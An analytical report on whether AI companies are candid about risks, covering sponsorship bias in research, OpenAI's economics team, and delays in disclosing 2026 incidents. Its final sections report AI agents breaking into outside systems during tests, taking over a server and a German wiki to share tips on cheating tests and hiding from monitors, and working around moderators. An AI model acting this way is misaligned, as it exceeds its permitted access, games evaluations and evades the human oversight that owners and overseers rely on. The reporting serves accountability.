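Anthropic listed in November. *Anthropic pares IPO gains as shares slide 5% in after-hours trading* (Mascarenhas, Reinicke and Cha) reports that investors wanted seven times as many shares as were on offer, and that the price rose from $83 to $97.17 on the first day. The warnings about AI's dangers clearly had not scared these investors away, but they may not have attracted them either, because Anthropic's fast-growing revenue would explain the demand by itself.

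The companies' treatment of their own staff also fits the marketing theory poorly. According to thezvi's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, AI companies discourage current employees from discussing extinction risk in public, mostly through cultural pressure. A company that wanted to spread fear would presumably let them talk, though it might also want strict control over who delivers the message. According to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that the fear was "not a marketing stunt" and that many executives soften their language for the press. His post is first-hand testimony that people in these companies say less than they believe, although it names no executive.

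### Amodei's call to slow down

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies coordinate how fast they advance, and that countries cooperate on the same goal. Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators without waiting for others. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, and Elon Musk, who founded xAI, posted "Dario is right", according to the news agency ANI.

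A company risks little by proposing coordination if its rivals are unlikely to agree. Suppose that a joint pause would cost a company $10 billion, but there is only a 1 per cent chance that every rival will join. The expected cost of the offer is then $100 million, and the company gets credit for it immediately. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and puts the chance of human extinction at about 50 per cent, thinks that companies use the difficulty of coordination as an excuse. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that he told Reuters they overstate the need for coordination and could simply stop. Anthropic had already cited competition in February as a reason for dropping its promise to pause.

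Mark Zuckerberg disagreed. A few days after the essay, he implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, and mentioned that Meta had delayed one of its own Muse models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, had been relaxed about AI for years and told the New Yorker in 2023 that he had never worried about it. Both men nevertheless joined Amodei and Musk on 29 September in signing a White House accord meant to address Americans' fears about AI. The accord was voluntary, so their signatures are weak evidence of how dangerous they think AI is.

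### Do companies with other businesses worry less?

Leaders of companies that earn a great deal from AI, such as Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, have mostly played down its dangers. If alarm sold AI, they should be raising it too. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told WIRED in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of human-level AI. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped in 2018. Zuckerberg said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid.

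According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, when Zuckerberg first met Musk in 2014, he tried to persuade Musk to tone down his warnings because he did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook could harm the world with AI. This is unusually direct evidence of a commercial reason to play down the danger, though it comes from one reporter's account of a private meeting.

The pattern has exceptions. Sundar Pichai, who runs Google, said in 2023 that humanity might lose control of AI, and Google owns DeepMind, whose leader has warned about the danger for years. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, signed a public statement in 2023 on the risk of extinction from AI. These few exceptions matter because the comparison covers only about ten companies.

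The difference has at least two plausible explanations. One is that Olson's argument applies more strongly to young AI developers, which need investors and recruits who believe that AI will change everything. A large company doesn't need dramatic forecasts to get noticed, and it has an established business that regulators could damage. Another is that people already preoccupied with the danger may have been more likely to found or join specialised AI companies. Amodei's record before Anthropic supports this explanation in his case.

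### The test of costly action

An executive who does not believe in the danger can warn about it in an interview as easily as one who does. Actions that lose money are better evidence of sincerity, provided that a company that did not believe its own warnings would be unlikely to take those actions.

Suppose that half of the companies that warn about their models are sincere. After a bad test, 60 per cent of the sincere companies would cancel a release, but only 10 per cent of the insincere ones would. If a company cancels, the chance that it is sincere rises from 50 per cent to

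0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1) = 0.86.

Suppose lawyers and customers would push half of the insincere companies to cancel as well. The figure is then 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.5), or 55 per cent, so cancelling is almost no evidence that a company is sincere.

On 28 September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. Shelving it probably cost OpenAI sales in a year when the company fell behind its own revenue targets, so it was much more expensive than publishing an essay about AI's dangers.

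But OpenAI had commercial and legal reasons to shelve the model, apart from any concern about human extinction. Businesses don't want an assistant that exceeds its instructions. The company was also under scrutiny for the Hugging Face break-in, and Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI's models had also reached computer systems controlled by the Australian and Canadian governments. If a model had broken into another system after OpenAI released it despite failed internal tests, the company would have had difficulty arguing in court that the harm was unforeseeable.

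OpenAI also paused part of its training for two weeks in August, after the Hugging Face break-in, and paused training of its most advanced models in September. Anthropic disclosed on 31 August that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. These pauses delayed products, and the companies still had to pay for computing capacity they had already ordered. They may have limited their losses by using some of the idle chips to serve paying customers. OpenAI got some publicity in return. When the Associated Press asked about the companies' motives for their warnings, OpenAI's spokeswoman mentioned the September pause.

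Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* mentions the theory that AI companies want a slowdown so that they can spend less on a race nobody can win. This could explain a call for all companies to slow down together, since each might then avoid building its next round of data centres. It is a weaker explanation for one company pausing alone, because that company would still have to honour its contracts for existing capacity while rivals caught up.

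The shelved model and the pauses are fairly good evidence that the companies took specific failures seriously. They are weaker evidence that the companies took the risk of extinction seriously, because a company would respond to the same failures to avoid lawsuits. Zuckerberg, for example, accepted a delay to Meta's Muse model for safety while arguing that the industry did not need to slow down.

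### How both incentives can hold at once

A company can profit from alarm and from reassurance, because it talks to several audiences about several dangers.

| Audience | Alarming message that helps the company | Reassuring message that helps the company |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | AI will be powerful enough to transform the world | Regulators won't stop us, and our own models are under control |
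| Business customers | Our model finds flaws that human experts missed | Our model won't exceed its instructions |
| Legislators | Only careful, well-funded companies should build this | Strict new duties for those companies are unnecessary |
| Recruits | This work may decide humanity's future | We take safety more seriously than our rivals do |

Companies' alarming messages are mostly about AI in general or its future power, while their reassuring ones are mostly about their own products and conduct. A company might therefore overstate the chance of extinction and also understate the chance that its AI agents will break into someone's computers this year. So its public warnings are poor evidence that it is candid about its own failures, and even if it exaggerates a distant danger, its current models may still be unsafe.

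## Company research on its own products

A research paper on how an AI product affects jobs or safety should be more reliable than an interview, because readers can examine its methods. But the company that sells the product often pays for the paper. AI companies have done this kind of research for only a few years, so the best evidence on how sponsorship affects research comes from older industries.

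### What drug trials show

The funding effect is the tendency of sponsored research to reach conclusions that suit the sponsor. Drug companies pay for many of the trials of their own drugs, and researchers have measured the effect in these trials many times. Andreas Lundh and colleagues pooled these measurements in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review for Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical evidence. The review covers 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other funding.

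Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 60 per cent of independent studies found that a drug worked, about 76 per cent of sponsored ones would. Chance is unlikely to explain either gap, though the reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions. They had only four papers on side effects, too few to show a difference either way. According to Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017), the senior author, Lisa Bero, called the review "definitive evidence" of bias, which may overstate its findings.

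The sponsored studies did as well as the others on most standard checks, and better on blinding, which means keeping patients or doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. Readers therefore could not have spotted the bias by looking for sloppy methods.

*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) found that antidepressants and antipsychotics looked 49 per cent more effective when their makers sponsored the trial than when the same drugs were tested against the same rivals without their makers' money. Comparing the same drugs under different sponsors accounts for the possibility that companies pay for trials of drugs that really are better. For example, Wyeth, which made the antidepressant Effexor, paid for 14 trials of it against Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of them, but in only one of three trials with other funding.

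*Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes* found no significant link between industry funding and positive conclusions in 67 trials of infant formula with added probiotics and similar ingredients. But 80 per cent of the industry-funded trials reached a positive conclusion, compared with 64 per cent of the 11 trials that declared other funding. That gap is about as large as Cochrane's, so the sample may have been too small to confirm it.

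Animal tests of statins, drugs that lower cholesterol, are an exception. Industry-funded studies reported smaller benefits than others did, according to *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies*. This may be because a company deciding whether to pay for expensive human trials would lose money if flattering animal results misled it. AI companies likewise need accurate tests to build working products, so they may be franker about their research with their engineers than with their customers.

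### How money shapes results without fraud

A sponsor can influence research by choosing the question. An AI company can study how many minutes its product saves an office worker without studying whether employers then hire fewer people. An honest answer to the first question could still leave the public too optimistic about the product's effects.

The sponsor can also choose what to compare its product with. *Pharmaceutical industry sponsorship and research outcome and quality*, an earlier review of 30 studies, suggested that unsuitable comparison treatments were one reason for favourable results. Oostrom confirms that drug companies tend to test their products against weaker ones. An AI company could similarly compare people who use its assistant with people who have no software, when most users would otherwise choose a cheaper rival.

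Selective publication can mislead readers even if every study is sound. Suppose an AI product has no effect on hiring, and many unbiased studies each estimate the effect with a standard error of 5 percentage points. About half will show an increase in hiring by chance. If the company publishes only those, the average published effect will be an increase of about 4 points.

Selective publication was the main problem in the drug trials. Trials were more likely to be published if the manufacturer's drug did well, and when Oostrom added unpublished trials to the data, most of the sponsorship effect disappeared. From 2005, leading medical journals refused to publish trials that were not registered in advance. The sponsorship effect was smaller after that, and smaller among registered trials than unregistered ones. Other research practices changed in the same years, so registration may not explain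 the whole decline.

A sponsor can also influence how a paper describes its results. Six papers in the Cochrane review checked whether studies' conclusions matched their results, and those of sponsored studies matched less often. Wording probably matters even more in an AI company's report, because most readers will see only the summary or a headline.

### What Exxon knew and what it said

From the late 1970s, Exxon's scientists did good research on how much fossil fuels would warm the planet, which the company then contradicted in public. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) reviewed 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed publications by company scientists, and found 16 temperature projections from 1977 to 2003. Twelve came from models that Exxon's scientists had built or run, mostly with academic partners.

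They compared each projection with the temperatures later observed, and counted it as accurate if the difference was within the margin of statistical uncertainty. Ten of the 16 projections passed (63 per cent). Some documents gave several projections for different levels of carbon dioxide. When each graph or table was counted only once, 10 of 12 passed (83 per cent). Projections with wide error bars pass such a test more easily, but the company's average forecast was also close to that of independent scientists, at about 0.2 degrees of warming per decade.

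In 2000 ExxonMobil's chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that the world lacked "a sufficient scientific understanding of climate change to make reasonable predictions". His successor, Rex Tillerson, was still talking about uncertainty over the main causes in 2013, although the company's own scientists had by then been making reasonable predictions about climate change for more than 30 years.

Supran and colleagues could study only the internal documents that had become public, which may not be typical. Their paper also discloses that two of them have advised on lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns to sell oil shares. But anyone can compare the old graphs with the temperature record, so readers don't have to rely on the researchers' neutrality.

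Five of the 12 Exxon documents that contained climate projections were peer-reviewed papers, so some of the company's climate science was public. In the Harvard Gazette's *Exxon disputed climate findings for years. Its scientists knew better* (2023), Supran said the company had contributed "quietly to climate science" while "loudly promoting doubt" about it. Critics of AI companies could therefore start by comparing the companies' published research with their executives' speeches, without waiting for a leak. Anthropic's pattern in 2026 was the opposite of Exxon's, because its head of economics was less worried about jobs than its chief executive was.

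A shared motive is not enough to support Yampolskiy's comparison between AI developers and oil companies. Supran and colleagues could check internal oil-company forecasts, whose dates were known, against decades of temperature readings. No similar set of internal forecasts from an AI company has become public, and it is too early to judge the accuracy of most forecasts about AI and employment.

### OpenAI's economists

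The most specific claim that an AI company held back research on job losses is about OpenAI. In December 2025, WIRED reported that the company had become reluctant to publish economic research with bad news, such as the number of jobs AI might replace. WIRED cited four unnamed sources, according to CleanTechnica's *OpenAI Pushing Propaganda Over Research, Researchers Who Quit Argue* (2025).

Tom Cunningham, a researcher on OpenAI's economics team, left in September. In a farewell message to colleagues, he described a tension between doing rigorous research and serving as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025). At least one other team member had also left in recent months.

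After Cunningham's departure, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, addressed these concerns in an internal message. "My POV on hard subjects is not that we shouldn't talk about them," he wrote. But he added that OpenAI was putting AI into the world as well as doing research, so "we are expected to take agency for the outcomes". Kwon may have meant that OpenAI should help solve the problems it describes. Staff could also have taken him to mean that the company should hold bad news until it had a solution to announce with it.

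OpenAI denied suppressing research. Its spokesman, Rob Friedlander, said the company had expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, and that the team studied possible disruption as well as benefits. A growing team can still withhold particular results, so the expansion doesn't show whether OpenAI suppressed any.

Cunningham's departure and Kwon's message are better documented than the claim that OpenAI became more guarded. Cunningham now works for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and WIRED saw Kwon's message. The claim about OpenAI comes from unnamed people, and neither eWeek nor Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* identifies a study that the company blocked. Without a specific study, outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI suppressed a sound result or rejected a weak paper.

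Chatterji reportedly answers to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, whom Gizmodo describes as an expert in damage control. This is a conflict of interest in Thompson's sense even if Lehane has never changed the team's work, because someone responsible for the company's reputation has authority over a team whose findings may damage it.

Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, publicly complained about publication limits when he left in October 2024. He wrote that the company had become so prominent, and people reviewed its publications from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on everything that mattered to him. That sounds more like caution than an order to hide a danger. OpenAI then disbanded his team and put its economic researchers under Chatterji, according to Fortune (2024). Fortune also reported that Sam Altman had earlier rebuked Helen Toner,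 then an OpenAI board member, for co-writing an AI safety paper that implicitly criticised the company.

### What the team has published since

The accusations continued into 2026. tportal's *OpenAI tvrdi*, relaying a Financial Times interview, reports that some academics accused OpenAI of choosing research that favoured its technology. Chatterji replied that his team's data increasingly let it study what was really happening, not just theories. But a company with good data can still publish selectively.

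OpenAI has published large estimates of the number of jobs at risk from AI. Its April 2026 report, *The AI jobs transition framework*, found that 18 per cent of American jobs faced a relatively high risk of automation in the short term, and that 24 per cent might see employment decline. The analysis covered about 148 million jobs, so these shares come to roughly 27 million and 36 million.

Earlier studies had mostly examined which tasks AI could do. OpenAI explains that the framework also covers whether a person is still central to the work, and whether lower prices would raise demand enough to keep people employed. *A More Nuanced Analysis of AI's Effect on Jobs*, published in National Review, called the paper insightful. These questions are sensible, but answering them takes more judgement than listing tasks. If the researchers expect demand to grow strongly, fewer jobs will look threatened,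 and a company that sells AI would prefer that result.

Much of the press coverage was reassuring. Axios, which saw the research first, headlined its story *New AI jobs risk paper posits less doom and gloom* (2026). Morningstar reported that "just 18%" of jobs, or 27 million, were at higher risk. The word "just" was the journalist's, but it shows how such a figure can be presented as good news.

In July, OpenAI analysed more than 800,000 messages from American ChatGPT users for *How AI is expanding what people do at work* (2026). Among messages about tasks specific to an occupation, 43.5 per cent concerned an occupation other than the user's own. The paper gives the example of a salesperson who explores customer data that might once have gone to an analyst. This is good for the salesperson, but the analyst may have lost some work. OpenAI could have used the same figure as the starting point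 for a report on which specialists are losing tasks to their colleagues.

OpenAI's *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026), a sequel published in September, suggested that jobs might broaden even if their titles stayed the same. OpenAI's website files it under "Global Affairs", the name of Lehane's department. That label is unusual for independent research, but it doesn't show that his staff influenced the findings.

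In November, OpenAI's team published *Work at the Frontier* (2026), a study with Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers. Its summary highlights changing demand and larger budgets for AI-related projects, but clients can spend more on those projects while spending less on freelancers overall. Upwork also has a commercial interest in findings that suggest freelancers will still be needed.

These publications look more like favourable framing than a refusal to discuss job losses. They can't show what the team left out, though.

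### Do missing topics show suppression?

Strauss and colleagues also counted what AI companies publish about safety and looked for gaps. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, covering January 2020 to March 2025. With help from an OpenAI model, they identified 1,178 as research on safety or reliability and sorted these into eight categories.

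The companies concentrated on testing and on alignment, which means getting a model to behave as its developers intend. Research on bias against particular groups was much more prominent at the universities. Safety and reliability made up 16 per cent of the companies' papers and 12 per cent of the universities', so the companies were not avoiding the subject as a whole.

Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for terms linked to risks in everyday use. The table shows some of their counts as rates because the universities published more than twice as many papers in total. It splits credit for joint papers between institutions.

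| Topic | Company papers per 1,000 | University papers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Factual and coding errors | 16 | 8 |
| Medicine | 6 | 15 |
| Misinformation | 5 | 15 |
| Finance | 6 | 10 |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 4 | 4 |

The companies wrote about errors twice as often as the universities did. Errors annoy customers, so this research also improves the product. Universities have medical schools and hospitals, which could explain why they publish more on medicine. The gap in misinformation research is harder to interpret. Universities employ more people who study politics and the media, but a company might also prefer not to publish evidence that its chatbot spreads falsehoods.

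Companies publish on persuasion and flattery at about the same rate as universities. If they were suppressing embarrassing topics across the board, we would expect a much lower rate. But the comparison includes only six company papers, and no paper from either group dealt with addiction to chatbots or emotional attachment to them. Counting papers by topic also can't show whether a company published its reassuring results on persuasion and withheld the alarming ones.

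Strauss and colleagues blame the gaps on both commercial incentives and a philosophy that gives great weight to unlikely catastrophes. They argue that AI companies have focused too much on models that might act on their own and too little on harm from ordinary use. This criticism is closer to Meredith Whittaker's complaint about distraction than to Hinton's claim that companies downplay the risks. Strauss and colleagues also found signs that publication fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. They suggest that DeepMind may be hiding research from competitors, which would also keep it from the public.

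In 2024, Delaney and colleagues tried to predict which kinds of safety research companies would pay for. They considered whether each kind would help a company's reputation, satisfy regulators or make its products more useful. They thought companies were likely to fund research on robustness, which means performing reliably in unfamiliar situations, because customers need it before they can trust AI with important work. They thought research to stop models from seeking power was less likely to be funded, because it might also make models less able to pursue goals for their users.

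They expected three areas to stay neglected without outside money: the risk from AI systems interacting with each other, on which they had found no company papers; building deliberate demonstrations of misbehaviour; and designing systems that are safe from the start. Companies can do more than these incentives suggest, as Anthropic did when it published its blackmail test.

Delaney and colleagues also note that a company might design safety tests that its models can easily pass. The number of safety papers would then rise even though the public had learned little. The researchers add that some work on robustness should stay private because it could help attackers. A company that withholds a paper may therefore be taking a sensible precaution.

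Topic counts are thus weak evidence of suppression, because a company may have no staff who work on a subject, or may leave it to universities that do it better. The allegation about OpenAI's economists is more serious because OpenAI hired them to study the subject on which it allegedly held back research. If they finished a sound study of job losses and the company shelved it, specialisation would not justify that decision.

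### Outside economists and company data

In June 2026 OpenAI launched the Economic Research Exchange. Republic World's *OpenAI Wants Economists to Study AI's Real Impact on Jobs and Businesses* describes it as a programme to fund independent research. OpenAI lists 14 researchers or teams in the first group, from universities including Yale, Columbia and Berkeley. Three professors also work part-time on OpenAI's own team as "economists in residence", and three doctoral students are visiting researchers.

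Outside researchers who work with OpenAI can criticise it more easily than its employees can, because they have careers elsewhere. But OpenAI selects them, supports their projects and may hold data they need for their next paper. An economist who hopes to be invited back has a reason to avoid embarrassing the company, even if nobody asks her to change anything.

OpenAI could also get favourable research by supporting people whose earlier findings suit it. Anders Humlum, a member of the first group, had already co-written the Danish study that weakened the case that AI is causing young people's employment to fall. If he reports something similar with OpenAI's support, his earlier work is a reason to doubt that the support changed his conclusion. Readers would still need to know whether OpenAI turned down economists with more pessimistic findings.

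They would also need to know who chose each question and whether the company can delay or block a paper. OpenAI's list of participants doesn't include this information. Strauss and colleagues write, without giving figures, that academic partnerships with AI companies typically limit access tightly and require the company's approval to publish.

OpenAI's economists write in *The “How” and “Why”*, a newsletter post on their research plans, that a small team in an AI company can't be "the sole source of truth". Their agenda includes the distribution of economic power, a subject that could easily produce results their employer dislikes. In October 2026 they released data on 165 kinds of work that people do with ChatGPT in nearly 100 countries. OpenAI's *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026) says researchers can combine the data with other economic statistics. But the data cover consumers,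 so researchers can learn little from them about businesses that buy AI to reduce their staff.

Anthropic has published similar information since at least March 2025 in its Economic Index, a series of reports on the tasks people use Claude for. Strauss and colleagues complained that Clio, Anthropic's tool for studying conversations without identifying users, covered only people who used the Claude app. It left out businesses that build Claude into their own software, where AI would be most likely to take over a whole job.

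A company's data can still help outsiders reach conclusions the company may not like. To link young workers' falling employment to automation, Brynjolfsson and colleagues needed data on how people use Claude. The finding did not require Anthropic's approval, because Anthropic did not control the payroll records they also used.

A company's own estimates are harder to check. OpenAI's economists reported that AI saves the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day. According to tportal, Anthropic published research suggesting that people who ask Claude for advice on preparing food cut their cooking time by 75 per cent. Nobody can tell from a record of the conversation alone how long the cooking would have taken without Claude's advice.

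Strauss and colleagues propose letting approved academics see limited samples of usage data, accredited auditors see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators demand whatever they need. Companies would get some legal protection in return, because detailed records might otherwise help people sue them. Researchers could then study questions that a company would rather avoid, provided that the company doesn't decide who is approved.

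### What a declaration tells the reader

Medical journals commonly require authors to describe the sponsor's role in designing, running and publishing a study, but often fail to enforce this, according to the Cochrane reviewers cited by TranspariMED (2017). *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* examined 95 statin trials with declared industry funding. Only 20 described the sponsor's role, and in 19 of those the sponsor had supplied the drug, analysed data or helped write the paper.

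Access to the underlying evidence is also uneven. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 influential trials with industry sponsors. Readers could get the full protocol (the plan for running the trial) for 359 of them, but the researchers classed the data as available to others for only five.

Machine-learning conferences have adopted part of this system. NeurIPS, one of the largest, tells authors to declare their funding and related financial interests in the final version of a paper. Authors leave the declaration out of the version that reviewers see, because it could identify them. This protects authors from prejudice, but it also means that reviewers don't know who paid for the work and can't scrutinise sponsored papers more closely.

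OpenAI published its 2026 reports on jobs on its own website, where journal and conference rules don't apply. Readers can see that the authors work for OpenAI, but they would learn more if the company disclosed whether the authors own its shares, who chose the question, and whether Lehane's department could ask for changes.

Even a full declaration covers only published papers. The sponsorship effect is smaller among registered drug trials, which strengthens the case for a register of AI companies' studies of jobs and safety. Each entry should state the question and the planned comparison, though some entries would need to stay confidential for security reasons. A register would not stop a company from choosing convenient questions.

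## How companies report incidents and rate their own models

Nobody outside OpenAI can say which economic studies it shelved, if any. Break-ins by AI agents are easier to check, because each has a date and a victim that may have its own records. Several times in 2026, agents accessed outside organisations' computers without permission, mostly while their developers were training or testing them. One measure of a company's candour is how long it waited to tell the victim and the public after learning of a break-in.

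The Medicare dates below come from emails and text messages that an Australian minister released to parliament, as Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported. The dates for Hugging Face and for Anthropic's cases come from the companies' own reports. A dash marks a missing detail.

| Case | What happened | Company found out | Told those affected | Public heard | Who revealed it |
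|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | Agents in a security test broke into the company's systems, 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July (the break-in); 21 July (OpenAI's role) | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| OpenAI: German wiki | For about two months, agents used a public website to share ways of cheating in tests | Weeks before the public, according to unnamed staff | — | 4 September | Outside researchers and Reuters |
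| OpenAI: Medicare | An agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal, 19 June Australian time | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September | Australia's prime minister |
| Anthropic: three organisations | Models in security tests broke into real systems, from April | 24 July | 27 July (one organisation had not yet responded by 30 July) | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Google: Gemini | Agents reached outside systems, May | — | — | September | A press report |
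| Meta | A model in a security test reached outside systems | — | — | By 10 August | — |

### Hugging Face: slow to notice, quick to tell

OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public about its role almost as soon as it knew. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, an internal alarm went off on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had announced a break-in. The next day, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files their agents had stored, and contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the break-in, and the companies realised that they were probably investigating the same event. OpenAI published its first statement on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026). *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives the same sequence, based on a talk by OpenAI staff at a security conference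 in August. OpenAI's decision to contact Hugging Face suggests that it was not trying to hide its part.

But OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs well before this, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) pointed out. By late May, agents in training were leaving each other notes on an internal server, and one OpenAI team saw an agent doing this and reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to a security test in which agents were using the server as a message board, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after the server crashed, OpenAI found that agents had taken control of it. The company shut the server down, tightened its defences and resumed its security tests on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet the next day.

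OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for detecting incidents didn't know about the message board in early July, although their own responders had identified it a week earlier. This looks more like a failure to pass bad news on to leaders than a decision to deceive outsiders. A company in a hurry may be slower to stop a test, but an on-call engineer at any company could misjudge an alarm. OpenAI conceded that some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

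Anthropic started checking its own tests two days after OpenAI's announcement and found break-ins going back to April. If OpenAI had warned the industry in late May, its rivals could have made the same check about two months sooner.

### The German wiki: weeks of silence

Late detection can't explain the case of DseWiki, a largely dormant German programming wiki. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) describes how AI agents made more than 15,000 edits there, swapping tips on cheating, hacking and hiding their behaviour from human monitors. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). About half of the agents' accounts had names referring to OpenAI. When moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted a workaround for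 the others.

The Nightingale Collective, a group of independent researchers, pieced this together and published it on 4 September. The group noticed that the activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI had looked at the site, and inferred that the company had found out and shut the agents down. Unnamed OpenAI employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had pressured staff. As Nolan reports it, that denial is narrower than the accusation because it doesn't cover executives who aren't lawyers.

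OpenAI acknowledged on 5 September that it had not disclosed the episode. It argued that the behaviour resembled cases it had already made public and that the industry has no standard for reporting such incidents. Both points have some merit, since a company whose agents misbehave in thousands of test runs can't announce each one. But these agents had taken over a stranger's website, and its moderators were deleting pages without knowing who was writing them. Security doesn't justify the silence either, because anyone could already edit the site and there was no secret flaw to protect.

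The wiki is therefore the clearest sign of concealment in the table, although the claim about executives comes from anonymous sources. The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had sent it a report on the incident, but would not say when. EU law requires such reports for serious incidents, so OpenAI may have told a regulator about the wiki before it told the public.

### Medicare: where 97 days went

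Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the break-in at the Medicare portal 97 days after it happened. OpenAI didn't know about it for up to 54 of those days. It then knew for at least 29 days before telling the Australian government, which took another 14 days to tell the public.

OpenAI found the case during a review of its agents' past behaviour, begun after the Hugging Face break-in, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The review covered billions of runs, so it isn't surprising that this one took weeks to find. The 29-day delay in telling those affected is harder to excuse. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer whose message to OpenAI's economists had caused concern in 2025, explained the delay to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. He opened with an apology, according to the Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches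 but avoids full public glare* (2026). Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI "should have informed the impacted parties much sooner". He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to them.

That is a normal wish, but OpenAI could have written in August that one of its agents had entered the portal and that the company was still checking what the agent had read. Security doesn't explain the gap either, because although an unrepaired flaw is a good reason not to tell the public, it is an even better reason to tell the owner at once, before somebody with worse intentions finds it. Lawyers may have urged caution, since Australia is considering whether the break-in was illegal, but Kwon didn't give that reason.

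The way OpenAI reported the incident also made it look smaller. On 10 September it emailed an inbox that Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. The email described a "security vulnerability" that a model had identified, as security researchers' emails routinely do, though it went on to say that the model had used the flaw to read files. The agency's staff opened it the following afternoon, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after it arrived. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese was "deeply disappointed" by OpenAI's delay, but he also wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion. Messages between officials show that they were also concerned about publicity and worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready.

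Some of the timing suggests that OpenAI was withholding information as well as being slow. After the Hugging Face break-in, Congressmen Pat Ryan and Greg Casar wrote to ask OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan later said that the company had refused to answer. In a follow-up letter, Casar (2026) dates OpenAI's reply to 31 August and calls it "insufficient". By then the Medicare case had been on file with OpenAI's security team for at least 19 days. Ryan is a critic describing a private exchange, and refusing to answer isn't the same as denying that such cases existed. If he is right, though, OpenAI kept quiet about a known case when legislators asked directly, which is worse than failing to volunteer it. The email to Australia also went out six days after the wiki story broke, when keeping further secrets had become riskier, though the company may equally have needed until then to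 finish its checks.

However, OpenAI did report the breach itself, and Kwon agreed that it might never have come to light otherwise. The harm was small. OpenAI found no sign that its agent had seen patient records, and Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor". The company has also become faster at reporting incidents. It told the government of New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours, according to The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks*, and said it would support a law requiring companies to disclose such incidents.

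### Anthropic's three cases, and how one disclosure led to others

Anthropic responded faster after discovering an incident than any other company whose response can be dated, except OpenAI in the Hugging Face case. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company searched 141,006 test runs and found six in which its Claude models had broken into real systems. It wrote to the three affected organisations the following Monday and published its account three days later. It managed to reach two of them, and neither had noticed anything.

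No one at Anthropic knew about the problem during the long delay from April to July. The company said that it and its contractor Irregular, an Israeli start-up that runs security tests, had misunderstood each other about whether the test machines were connected to the internet. The models were told that the machines weren't connected. Anthropic admitted that closer monitoring would have caught the problem sooner.

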